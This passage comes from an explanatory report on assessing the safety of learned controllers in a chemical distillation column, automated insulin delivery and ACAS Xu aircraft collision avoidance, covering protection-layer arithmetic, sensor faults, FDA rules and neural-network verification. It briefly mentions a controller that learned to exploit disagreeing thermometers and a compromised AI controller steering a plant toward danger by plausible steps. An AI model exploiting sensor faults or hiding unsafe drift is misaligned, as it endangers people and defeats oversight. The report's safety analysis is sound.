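The function must now fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, the strictest end of SIL 2. If the company keeps the old function, it should expect a rupture every 10,000 years instead of every 100,000.

A stricter function costs money and effort. Many of its faults stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them, so for a simple function

PFD ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

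If the equipment has one hidden failure every 50 years and the plant tests it once a year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. To reach 0.001, the plant would have to test it about every five weeks or install duplicate equipment.

### How often does the learned controller cause a demand?

Four years without trouble cannot show that the learned controller achieves the 0.1 demands a year in the example. If demands occur at random, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rate × t), which is 5 percent when the rate is about 3/t. Even if the 35-day test caused no demands, it would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 31 a year. Four years without a demand would lower that limit to 0.75 a year, and reaching 0.1 would take 30 years. Neither of Yokogawa's announcements about the column gives how often alarms or interlocks acted, which would be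 more useful here than the steam saving.

Analysts face the same problem with ordinary control systems and partly rely on convention to deal with it. Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, they may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. That figure is based on long experience with familiar equipment, and applying it to a learned policy without further evidence would be generous.

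The learned controller could also be better than the person it replaced at Yokkaichi, who made dozens of adjustments a day, since people cause demands on the safety system too. But steadier control makes it tempting to run a plant closer to its limits, as with the warmer coolant that Phaidra proposes. Yokogawa lists running closer to limits among the benefits of advanced process control.

### Whether the shutdown system makes the controller irrelevant

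When an interviewer asked the Yokkaichi staff whether they had worried about the AI, one said no, because the plant had safety instrumentation and they could simply stop the AI. If the shutdown system is good enough, perhaps nobody needs to assess the learned controller.

The arithmetic supports this view more than the worked example suggests. If the controller caused a demand every day, a hidden fault in the safety function would meet a demand almost immediately. The accident rate would then depend on how often the function breaks, and extra demands would hardly change it. With one hidden failure every 50 years and the same relief valve, the upper limit is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 ruptures a year, or one in 5,000 years. A function with one hidden failure in 1,000 years would meet the target of one rupture in 100,000 years however badly the controller behaved.

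But a column that shuts down every day produces very little butadiene, and shutdowns and restarts are among the more dangerous operations in a chemical plant. The calculation also treats the layers as independent.

Shared sensors are the simplest way to lose that independence. Suppose the controller and the safety function read the same pressure sensor, which sticks at a normal value once in 100 years. The controller keeps adding heat because the pressure seems low enough, and the safety function does nothing for the same reason. Only the relief valve can then prevent a rupture, so ruptures from this cause alone occur 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, ten times the target. A higher SIL for the rest of the safety function would not lower this rate. Learning can make the problem worse, since a policy may learn to exploit a faulty sensor, as the chiller controller did when two thermometers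 disagreed.

The safety function therefore needs its own sensor. It also needs its own valve, because it cannot cut off the heat through one that has jammed open. With the new CENTUM arrangement, an analyst should not count the ordinary loops as a separate layer if they run on the same hardware as the learned policy.

An intruder can defeat several layers of protection at once, so multiplying their failure probabilities is meaningless. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that a compromised controller could appear to work normally while moving the plant towards danger in small, individually plausible steps. An attacker might alter the sensor data or the controller's objective. Koelemij concludes that AI must never have the authority to change shutdown logic, alter trip settings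 or bypass a safeguard.

He argues from engineering principles and cites no incidents, but at least one attack has targeted a plant's last line of defence. In 2017 intruders used malware now known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers made a mistake. No learned controller was involved, but the attack shows that separate safety equipment is not enough if it can be reached through the same network. A spring-loaded relief valve avoids this risk because it has no network connection.

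The hardest failures to rule out are those the original study never listed, because a safety function responds only to the conditions somebody chose for it. One of the Yokkaichi staff remarked that a person cannot operate two valves at the same time but the AI can. Suppose that, at some other plant, the designers had sized the relief valve for one heating valve stuck open, because operators only ever moved one at a time. A policy that opened both could produce more vapour than the relief valve can pass, and the column could rupture even though the relief valve opened on demand, as the analysis assumed.

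The plant should treat replacing operators with a learned controller as a process modification and repeat the HAZOP, with attention to combinations of commands that operators never used. Fixed limits on those combinations can then keep the controller within what the relief valve can handle. The quality of the controller still affects how often the shutdown system acts, but the limits make it much less likely that the shutdown system will encounter conditions it was not designed for.

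ENEOS Materials took roughly this approach. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," its manager told the conference. But another barrier, the operators' ability to take over, may weaken with time. If the AI stops, they have to adjust the valves by hand again, and after several years of automatic control some will have had little practice. Kansai Electric, a power company in the same METI casebook, worries that automating routine work will erode the skills it needs in an accident, and has started adding the key points of each job to its manuals alongside the steps. A plant like Yokkaichi could also switch the AI off from time to time and let the operators run the column.

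## Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes manage their blood glucose much as the operators at Yokkaichi managed their column, by taking readings and making small adjustments all day. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. If they have no insulin at all, acids called ketones build up in the blood and can make them dangerously ill within hours. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to confusion, seizures and occasionally death.

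In automated insulin delivery, a closed loop does most of this work. A sensor with a filament under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm in the pump or on a phone calculates a dose from the readings, and the pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin. Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and trials report the percentage of time it stays in this range.

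### Insulin acts slowly and in one direction

Automated insulin delivery is subject to delays in both sensing and insulin action. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by roughly five to ten minutes. Rapid-acting insulin takes about a quarter of an hour to start working, peaks after an hour or more and keeps working for several hours, while a glass of juice raises glucose much faster. Most systems on sale are therefore hybrids, in which the user announces each meal so that the pump can give insulin early. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* describes these announcements as a partial remedy for the slowness of insulin given under the skin. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that the announcements also introduce errors, because people misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter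 it.

An insulin pump cannot remove insulin from the body, so it can respond to an overdose only by pausing delivery. Suppose it has delivered 1.2 units too many to someone who normally gets a background supply of 1 unit an hour. Stopping the pump for 72 minutes withholds the same amount, but by then the effect of the surplus is already near its peak, and the effect of the pause comes later. The person may need sugar in the meantime. A controller must also track the insulin that has yet to act, or it will give a second dose because the first doesn't seem to have worked.

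Switching the pump off is safe only briefly, because ketones start to build up. When a system loses its sensor signal, it commonly returns to the background insulin rate that the person and their doctor programmed, which serves as the backup controller.

### Calculated and learned doses

Conventional algorithms use control methods familiar to chemical engineers. According to *The CRUMB study*, a comparison of two commercial systems, the MiniMed 780G uses PID control and the Tandem t:slim X2 uses model predictive control. A model predictive controller contains equations for how food and insulin change glucose. It predicts glucose over the next few hours for many possible dosing plans, delivers the first part of the best one and recalculates a few minutes later.

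A controller trained by reinforcement learning can do without such equations, as *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* explains. It learns by trial and error, which would be too dangerous to start on real patients, so it trains on simulated ones. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) names safety and inefficient training as obstacles to clinical use.

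Imitation is a more cautious way to use learning. Developers train a neural network to give the same doses as an algorithm that already works. The assessor can then compare the network's dose with the algorithm's for every input. The engineers at Yokkaichi had no such reference for their valves.

### A network trained to imitate an algorithm

In 2023, researchers at the University of Virginia tested on people a neural network trained on data from an existing insulin-dosing algorithm. The original algorithm was a model predictive controller that used differential equations for human metabolism, according to BiotechHunter's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*. The researchers ran it for about 4.5 million simulated days to produce the training data, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of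 seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026). The network computed a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 milliseconds for the original, which is useful because a pump has a small processor.

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the trial, in which 15 adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions at a hotel, one with each algorithm, in random order. They kept to their daily routines as closely as they could. Glucose was in range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original. Rodrigues and colleagues add that glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.88 percent of the time with the network and 1.79 percent with the original, or about 23 and 21 minutes per session. There were no adverse events.

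The two algorithms also ran side by side on identical inputs, and their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, an hour of that difference would change glucose by about 1.5 mg/dL. This is good evidence that the network copied the original closely under ordinary conditions. However, a small average difference can include rare large errors, and a close copy also repeats the original's mistakes.

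The trial could not establish much about rare harm because the network was in control for only 300 hours in total. By the calculation used for the distillation column, 300 hours without a severe event are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as 88 such events per person per year. The trial was also too small to establish formally that the network was no worse than the original. The researchers called for external safety supervision because it is hard to follow how a neural network arrives at a dose.

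### Simulated patients

Developers usually begin testing on simulated patients. The best known come from the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at Virginia and the University of Padua built. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepted it as a substitute for animal tests before human trials. It contains 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. Each is a set of values for equations that, in simplified form, keep this account:

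change in glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose the body uses without insulin − glucose that insulin removes

Further equations model digestion, the slow absorption of insulin and sensor error. Developers can double a meal dose or skip dinner a thousand times without hurting anyone, and they can test two algorithms on the same simulated patient on the same day.

The standard simulator leaves out much of what disturbs glucose levels in daily life, including exercise, illness, stress, alcohol and the slow digestion of a fatty meal. Later versions let a patient's response to insulin vary over the day, and some research groups have added their own exercise models. Behaviour is harder to include. The simulator doesn't model a patient eating a handful of sweets after an alarm, or the tube under the skin coming loose.

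These gaps matter more if the controller was trained in the same simulator used to test it. A controller trained by reinforcement learning may come to rely on a simplification in the simulator's equations, and it will then score well on a test that uses those equations. Testing on a second, independently built simulator would reveal some of these errors, but both simulators may leave out exercise.

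### From supervised sessions to home use

The University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) describes the university's next learned controller, a reinforcement-learning feature added to AIDANET, its experimental system for dosing insulin without user input. As usual, simulation came first, and the results helped win the FDA's permission for a trial with 16 adults. The participants were to use ordinary AIDANET at home for a week, try both versions for 18 hours each at a supervised site, and then use the new version at home while staff monitored them remotely.

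A larger follow-up trial, registered as *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, plans to enroll 50 participants and run from April 2026 to April 2027. Participants will use the learned version for four weeks, and AIDANET without the learned component and a hybrid system for two weeks each. Most visits take place by telephone or online, according to UVA Health's recruitment page of the same title. If all 50 finish and nobody has a severe event on the learned version, the upper limit will fall from 88 to about 0.8 events per person per year, which is still too high to rule out a serious problem.

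A smaller trial had already tested an imitating network in people's homes. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent a week on their usual treatment and a week on a version of AIDANET with a very small network. Time in range was 63.3 percent with usual treatment and 66.4 percent with the network, and time below 70 mg/dL was 0.9 percent and 1.6 percent, respectively. With six people, neither difference means much. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99 percent of the network's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the system doses every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent comes to about three doses a day, and an assessor would want to know the size of the largest difference among them.

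Fully automatic dosing does not require a learned controller. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a residential camp where 16 adolescents used open-source software with and without announcing meals, for three days in each mode. Time in range was around 80 percent throughout. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a clearer drop in a trial of MiniMed's new Vivera algorithm, where 24 adults averaged 82.3 percent time in range when they announced every meal and 73.8 percent when they announced none. These adults had managed their diabetes well before the trial, so people with poorer control may get different results.

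Trials on this scale are common in the field. Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe low glucose in any of their seven trials, but most were small and short. Conventional algorithms have had broader tests. Brown and colleagues, for example, tried a modified version of Tandem's Control-IQ for six weeks at four US sites, in participants ranging from preschoolers to adults.

A new framework, summarised by Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, sets the same targets for every technology. A fully closed-loop system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1 percent of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. Even systems in the lowest class must keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time. Systems in one of the highest classes must also prevent it from falling below 54 mg/dL during 30 minutes of moderate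 exercise. Neural-network systems have now reached phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval, but Isaacs notes uncertainty about how quickly they adapt to changes in daily activity. The exercise test is therefore a sensible addition, especially for a controller that learned from simulated patients who never exercised.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA lets manufacturers combine sensors, pumps and controllers from different companies. Between 2018 and 2019 it created a category for each part, with its own requirements.

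- An integrated glucose sensor has to meet numerical limits on accuracy. Among readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, for instance, more than 99 percent must be within 40 percent of the true value. No reading above 180 may occur when true glucose is below 70.
- An alternate controller enabled pump has to deliver doses accurately, communicate reliably and respond safely when it loses contact with the controller.
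- An interoperable automated glycaemic controller needs clinical data from the kind of people who will use it, and tests of whether they can operate it correctly. Its manufacturer must also specify which sensors and pumps it can work with and how it handles lost or faulty data.

Approving each part separately makes parts easier to replace, but it suits learned controllers less well. Two sensors can meet the same limits and still make different kinds of error, one drifting slowly and the other jumping abruptly. A network trained on the first would face a distribution shift with the second, so its manufacturer should test each combination.

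Learned controllers may also change after approval. Researchers at the University of Virginia hope that a network could learn from the person wearing it, and their *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) reports on a six-month study in which software adjusted the dosing system every two weeks. A manufacturer normally has to submit a new application for a significant change to a device, but since December 2022 US law has allowed it to get approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. A plan for an insulin controller might permit retraining on new data only if the new version passes a fixed set of simulated emergencies and never exceeds the old dose limits.

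### A sensor that reads too high

None of this testing protects the user if the controller gets a wrong reading. Suppose true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is also the target, but the sensor reads 170. One unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50. The controller calculates

dose = (170 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units

The right dose was zero. The 1.2 units lower glucose by 60, to 50 mg/dL, well below the usual lower limit of 70. If the sensor still reads 60 too high, it now shows 110. The controller appears to have worked perfectly, and the low-glucose alarm does not sound because it uses the same sensor.

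Smaller doses help only if the fault is brief. With a cap of 0.1 units every five minutes, one false reading lowers glucose by at most 5 mg/dL, but twelve in a row cause the controller to deliver the full 1.2 units in an hour. A persistent sensor error eventually becomes an equal and opposite error in the person's glucose, because the controller keeps adjusting insulin until the reading is on target. The numbers in the table are illustrative and are for a controller that does this with no other safeguards.

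| Sensor fault | Reading at a true 110 | Controller's response | True glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 60 too high | 170 | Gives extra insulin | Settles at 50 |
| Stuck at 170 | 170 | Keeps giving extra insulin | Keeps falling |
| Reads 60 too low | 50 | Stops insulin for a while | Settles at 170 |
| Stuck at 50 | 50 | Gives no insulin | Keeps rising |

A glucose sensor that reads 170 mg/dL when the true level is 110 is off by 55 percent. The FDA's limits allow errors that large in up to 1 percent of readings in this range, or nearly three a day per sensor. Three isolated errors a day would do little harm, but the same percentage could come from one sensor in a hundred being wrong all the time, which could seriously endanger its wearer.

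A better dosing algorithm would not solve the problem, and a learned safeguard might not either. Rodrigues and colleagues describe an exercise-aware system in which a neural network predicts low glucose and stops insulin delivery. If that network relied on the faulty sensor, it would probably miss the low glucose too. A faulty glucose sensor can keep producing plausible readings, whereas glare visibly degrades a car's camera image.

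Some sensors from three lots of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 gave falsely high glucose readings in 2024, according to the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*. Abbott had received two reports of injury and none of death.

### Abbott's 2025 correction

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a much larger fault with the opposite effect, in which some Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The company traced the cause to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the sensors in the United States. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. Abbott said in its November announcement that none of the seven deaths had occurred in the United States.

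Both notices warn about decisions made by people, who might eat too much carbohydrate or skip insulin because they trust a low reading. Neither breaks the injuries down by whether the person used an automatic loop, so the figures don't measure the risk from automated delivery.

In such a loop, the controller itself would withhold insulin, day and night. A constant error of 60 would hold glucose at about 170, which is undesirable but not an emergency. With a larger error, or a reading stuck at a low value, the pump might give almost no insulin for hours while ketones built up. Low-glucose alarms would make things worse by prompting the user to eat sugar. Harm from too little insulin usually develops more slowly than harm from an overdose, so the user has more time to notice thirst or nausea and check, but someone asleep may not notice.

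Limits on how long the pump may stay off would help, though they would also force it to deliver insulin during some real lows. A second measurement is a more reliable check. Abbott and the FDA advise users to test a drop of blood with a meter when the sensor reading does not match their symptoms. The meter is independent of the sensor, like the separate pressure sensor on a distillation column, but it helps only when somebody thinks to use it. Isaacs mentions that sensors measuring both ketones and glucose are coming, and these could raise the alarm automatically when insulin is missing. They would provide independent protection only if the ketone measurement kept working when the glucose measurement failed, which is not certain if both come from the same filament.

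## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners already carry an automatic, independent system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and researchers have tried to use neural networks in it. Route planning and air traffic control normally keep aircraft apart. If both fail, the collision avoidance system tracks the other aircraft (the intruder) and tells the pilot how to avoid it, usually less than a minute before they would collide. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that jet airliners now collide about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970.

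Most airliners use TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which follows hand-written rules. It projects both flight paths straight ahead, allows the pilot five seconds to react and picks the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough vertical distance. In simulations, TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews comply. But heavier air traffic has led to many unnecessary alerts, and the rules are hard to improve because a small edit can change the collision risk unpredictably.

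### A table computed by optimisation

ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the planned successor, uses a table instead. For each combination of positions, speeds and previous advisory, the table lists the expected cost of every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest.

To fill in the table, engineers first choose the penalties, which are large for a collision and small for an alert or a change of advice. They also specify how the intruder may accelerate and how long the pilot may take to respond. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

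cost(state, advisory) = penalty now + average of the lowest costs in the possible next states

The average gives more weight to more likely states. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert (invented figures). If the chance of collision is 1 percent without an alert and 0.1 percent with a climb, the expected penalty is 10 for doing nothing and 2 for climbing, so the system advises a climb. If a collision is certain either way, the penalty is 1,000 for doing nothing and 1,001 for climbing, so the system gives no advice. The real table has a region like this just before impact.

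Engineers wrote the model behind the table, so nothing in it is learned. Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, after a long programme of simulation and flight tests that included 279 scripted encounters and nine months of flying across the United States.

### Networks small enough for an aircraft

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and the table for these is much larger. It has seven inputs:

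- the distance to the intruder
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds of both aircraft (two inputs)
- the time until they lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right.

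The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a thinned-out version with 120 million states, which still needed over 2 GB. They wanted to shrink it to less than 120 MB so that the system could run on existing avionics without the expense of certifying new computers.

The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, with extra penalties for errors that would change the preferred advisory. The network took up 2.4 MB but needed 50 times as long as the table to compute an answer. They therefore replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each had six hidden layers with 45 units per layer, or 50 units per layer in the version that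 later studies used. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB and run about as fast as the table.

The large network gave different advice from the table in 2 percent of states, or 2.4 million states. In simulation, the early small networks had about 25 percent more near collisions than the table. After the researchers made the training data smoother and changed how they trained the networks, the rate fell to 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, nearly equal to the table's 1.47. The networks reversed their advice slightly more often than the table did.

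No published evidence shows that these networks entered service. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the accepted ACAS X as a table and mention neural network compression only as research. But the networks became a standard test for formal verification, which uses mathematics to check every input in a range instead of a sample.

### Proving a property of a network

A property for verification consists of bounds on the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. In one property from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the intruder is straight ahead and approaching:

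- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead
- intruder's relative heading at least 3.10 radians, almost directly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's speed at least 960
- requirement: "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Here too, the network advises the action with the lowest score, so the requirement means that it must advise a turn. A verification program, or solver, searches for an input within the bounds that breaks the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs within those bounds.

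The difficulty comes from the network's hidden units. Each one adds up weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit is either on and outputs its input z, or off and outputs 0. Once the solver fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As far as anyone knows, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

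A network with two units shows how this works. Let x be how far the intruder is to one side, between −1 and 1 mile, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. A quick estimate cannot prove this, because each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, which suggests that y could reach 2. Splitting the problem into cases determines whether the property holds.

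| First unit | Second unit | Possible when | Output | Can y exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | x ≥ 0 | y = x | No |
| Off | On | x ≤ 0 | y = −x | No |
| On | On | x = 0 only | y = 0 | No |
| Off | Off | x = 0 only | y = 0 | No |

The solver can skip some of this work. If it splits only on the first unit and assumes x ≥ 0, the input to the second unit cannot be positive, so that unit contributes nothing. If the property covers only x between 0.5 and 1, no split is needed.

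Reluplex, the solver that Katz, Barrett and colleagues built, delays splitting for as long as possible. Suppose it must find an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5, which requires the first unit to output 0.5. That unit's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which makes x equal 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting.

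### What the solvers have proved

Reluplex was the first solver to handle networks of this size. It proved the property about the approaching intruder for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours total. It took about 110 hours to prove a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, and ran out of time on four more. It also ran out of time on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large.

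After 11 hours, Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. In 35 networks, it found that "clear of conflict" could have the worst score even for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers judged this acceptable because the system is meant to favor its previous advice, so the fault was in the written property.

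Reluplex calculated with rounded numbers to save time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues regularly checked the accumulated rounding error, which makes a wrong result unlikely but does not rule one out.

Later solvers are routinely tested on the ACAS Xu networks in an annual competition. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark can total no more than six hours, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, whereas Reluplex had spent far longer than that on some single properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer, on a graphics processor, and splits the problem only where those ranges are too wide. It can also handle many other kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind language models. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one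 loses 150, which is sensible because these tools are meant to support safety claims.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates a property. These bounds are closer to the failure rates that aviation uses, but they depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which process images.

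Even with a better solver, verification requires a property to prove, and such properties are hard to write for networks that take images as input. ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because each of its networks has only five numerical inputs, all with physical meanings.

### Why the network is only part of the proof

A network can satisfy the property about the approaching intruder and still be useless if its earlier advice was wrong. At the speeds the property covers, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, which is too little to avoid a near collision, usually defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

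Such a proof is open-loop, because it covers only a single calculation by the network. A closed-loop proof also includes how the aircraft moves after each advisory and what the network then advises. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 networks across their full range of speeds and angles.

The researchers worked backwards from every possible near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and angles fed to the networks. For each group of positions, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. If the chain reached back to 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system switches on, the encounter could happen with rounded inputs. They then replayed each unsafe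 encounter without rounding to check that it was genuine.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one such encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft from beyond the system's range. The network commanded a turn as soon as it could, but the turn came too late. This failure may have little to do with the controller being learned, and Bak and Tran suggest a longer range as one possible remedy.

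In a more troubling case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path. A third failure may come from the way the inputs represent angles. The intruder's angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees as it passed directly behind the aircraft, although its position had hardly changed. The network's advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. Engineers could probably avoid the jump by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead.

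These problems had not been obvious in simulation. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used to evaluate the original networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches had none. The simulations also missed unsafe cases in which the controlled aircraft was flying fast. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, its highest speed in an unsafe case was 452 feet per second, but the backward search found an unsafe case at 882 feet per second.

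Engineers usually judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a system prevents 90 of 100 near collisions but causes 5 new ones, its risk ratio is 0.15, which looks good. But the ratio is an average, and as Bak and Tran point out, it does not show that some aircraft would have been safer without the system's advice.

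They did prove safety in a narrower setting, where the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But those speeds are above an airliner's cruising speed, so the result applies to few unmanned aircraft. It also applies only to networks that receive rounded inputs, so an engineer would have to build the rounding into the real system.

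An earlier closed-loop study proved safety for a simpler system with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran report that this proof took 227 hours of processor time, while their method checked the larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute. The older method is still useful because it can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay.

### What a proof has to assume

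Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the link between a proof about a model and a claim about a real machine:

proof about the model + assumptions that hold in reality → guarantee for the machine

A review of 104 papers on controllers, verification and run-time checks found that authors often described sensing assumptions vaguely and rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks. Bak and Tran state their assumptions much more explicitly, and the table compares these with what may happen in flight.

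| Assumption in the analysis | What may happen in flight |
|---|---|
| Sensors measure everything exactly | Transponder signals give only a rough angle to the intruder, with errors that persist from one reading to the next |
| The aircraft follows advice at once | A pilot needs time, and at 1,000 feet per second a five-second delay uses up almost a mile |
| The intruder flies straight at constant speed | It may turn, or follow advice from its own collision avoidance system |
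| The aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate and keeps its speed | It takes time to bank, and wind changes its path |
| Checking for a near collision once a second is enough | Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in 0.4 seconds |

The unsafe encounters are strong evidence of a problem, because the networks failed even under the assumptions of perfect sensors and instant obedience. The proof of safety is weaker evidence, because any of the complications these assumptions leave out could invalidate it. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to cover the moments between checks.

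Pilots may also receive conflicting instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed air traffic control instead of TCAS. Procedures now give priority to the collision avoidance system, so its advice has to be right even when a controller disagrees.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities allow a catastrophic failure, such as one that destroys an airliner, no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure and once in 100,000 for a major one. Engineers develop software with a level of rigor that matches the severity of the failure it could cause, with Level A for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous and C for major.

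Nobody can practically demonstrate the strictest target failure rate through flight testing. By the calculation used for the distillation column, demonstrating it at 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so the whole fleet would need about 40 years to fly that many.

Simulation helps, but it measures risk per encounter, while the safety target is set per flight hour. The final networks had a near collision in 1.45 of every 10,000 simulated encounters, and fewer than one in ten near collisions becomes a collision. That gives at most about 1.5 collisions per 100,000 encounters. At that rate, keeping collisions below one in a billion flight hours would require an aircraft to have such an encounter no more than once in about 14,500 hours. The comparison is rough, since the official target applies to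 equipment failures, but it shows how much collision avoidance depends on air traffic control to keep encounters rare.

A proof removes the need to count the network's failures, but failures of the proof's assumptions still have to be counted. If the sensors exceed their assumed error once in 100,000 hours, the proof does not cover what happens then, and something else has to protect the aircraft. The safety case must therefore include the sensors' failure rate.

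### Where certification stands

Aviation's software rules were not designed for machine learning. Under these rules, engineers normally write detailed requirements, develop the code in fixed stages and show that each part of the code meets its requirement. Developers of neural networks, however, repeatedly change the data and retrain, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

Europe has the most detailed guidance, though most of it is not yet binding. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. According to EASA's announcement, it covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. Proposed Issue 3, which EASA opened for a ten-week consultation, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be absent. EASA (2026) still listed Issue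 3 as a proposal in a paper for a conference that September.

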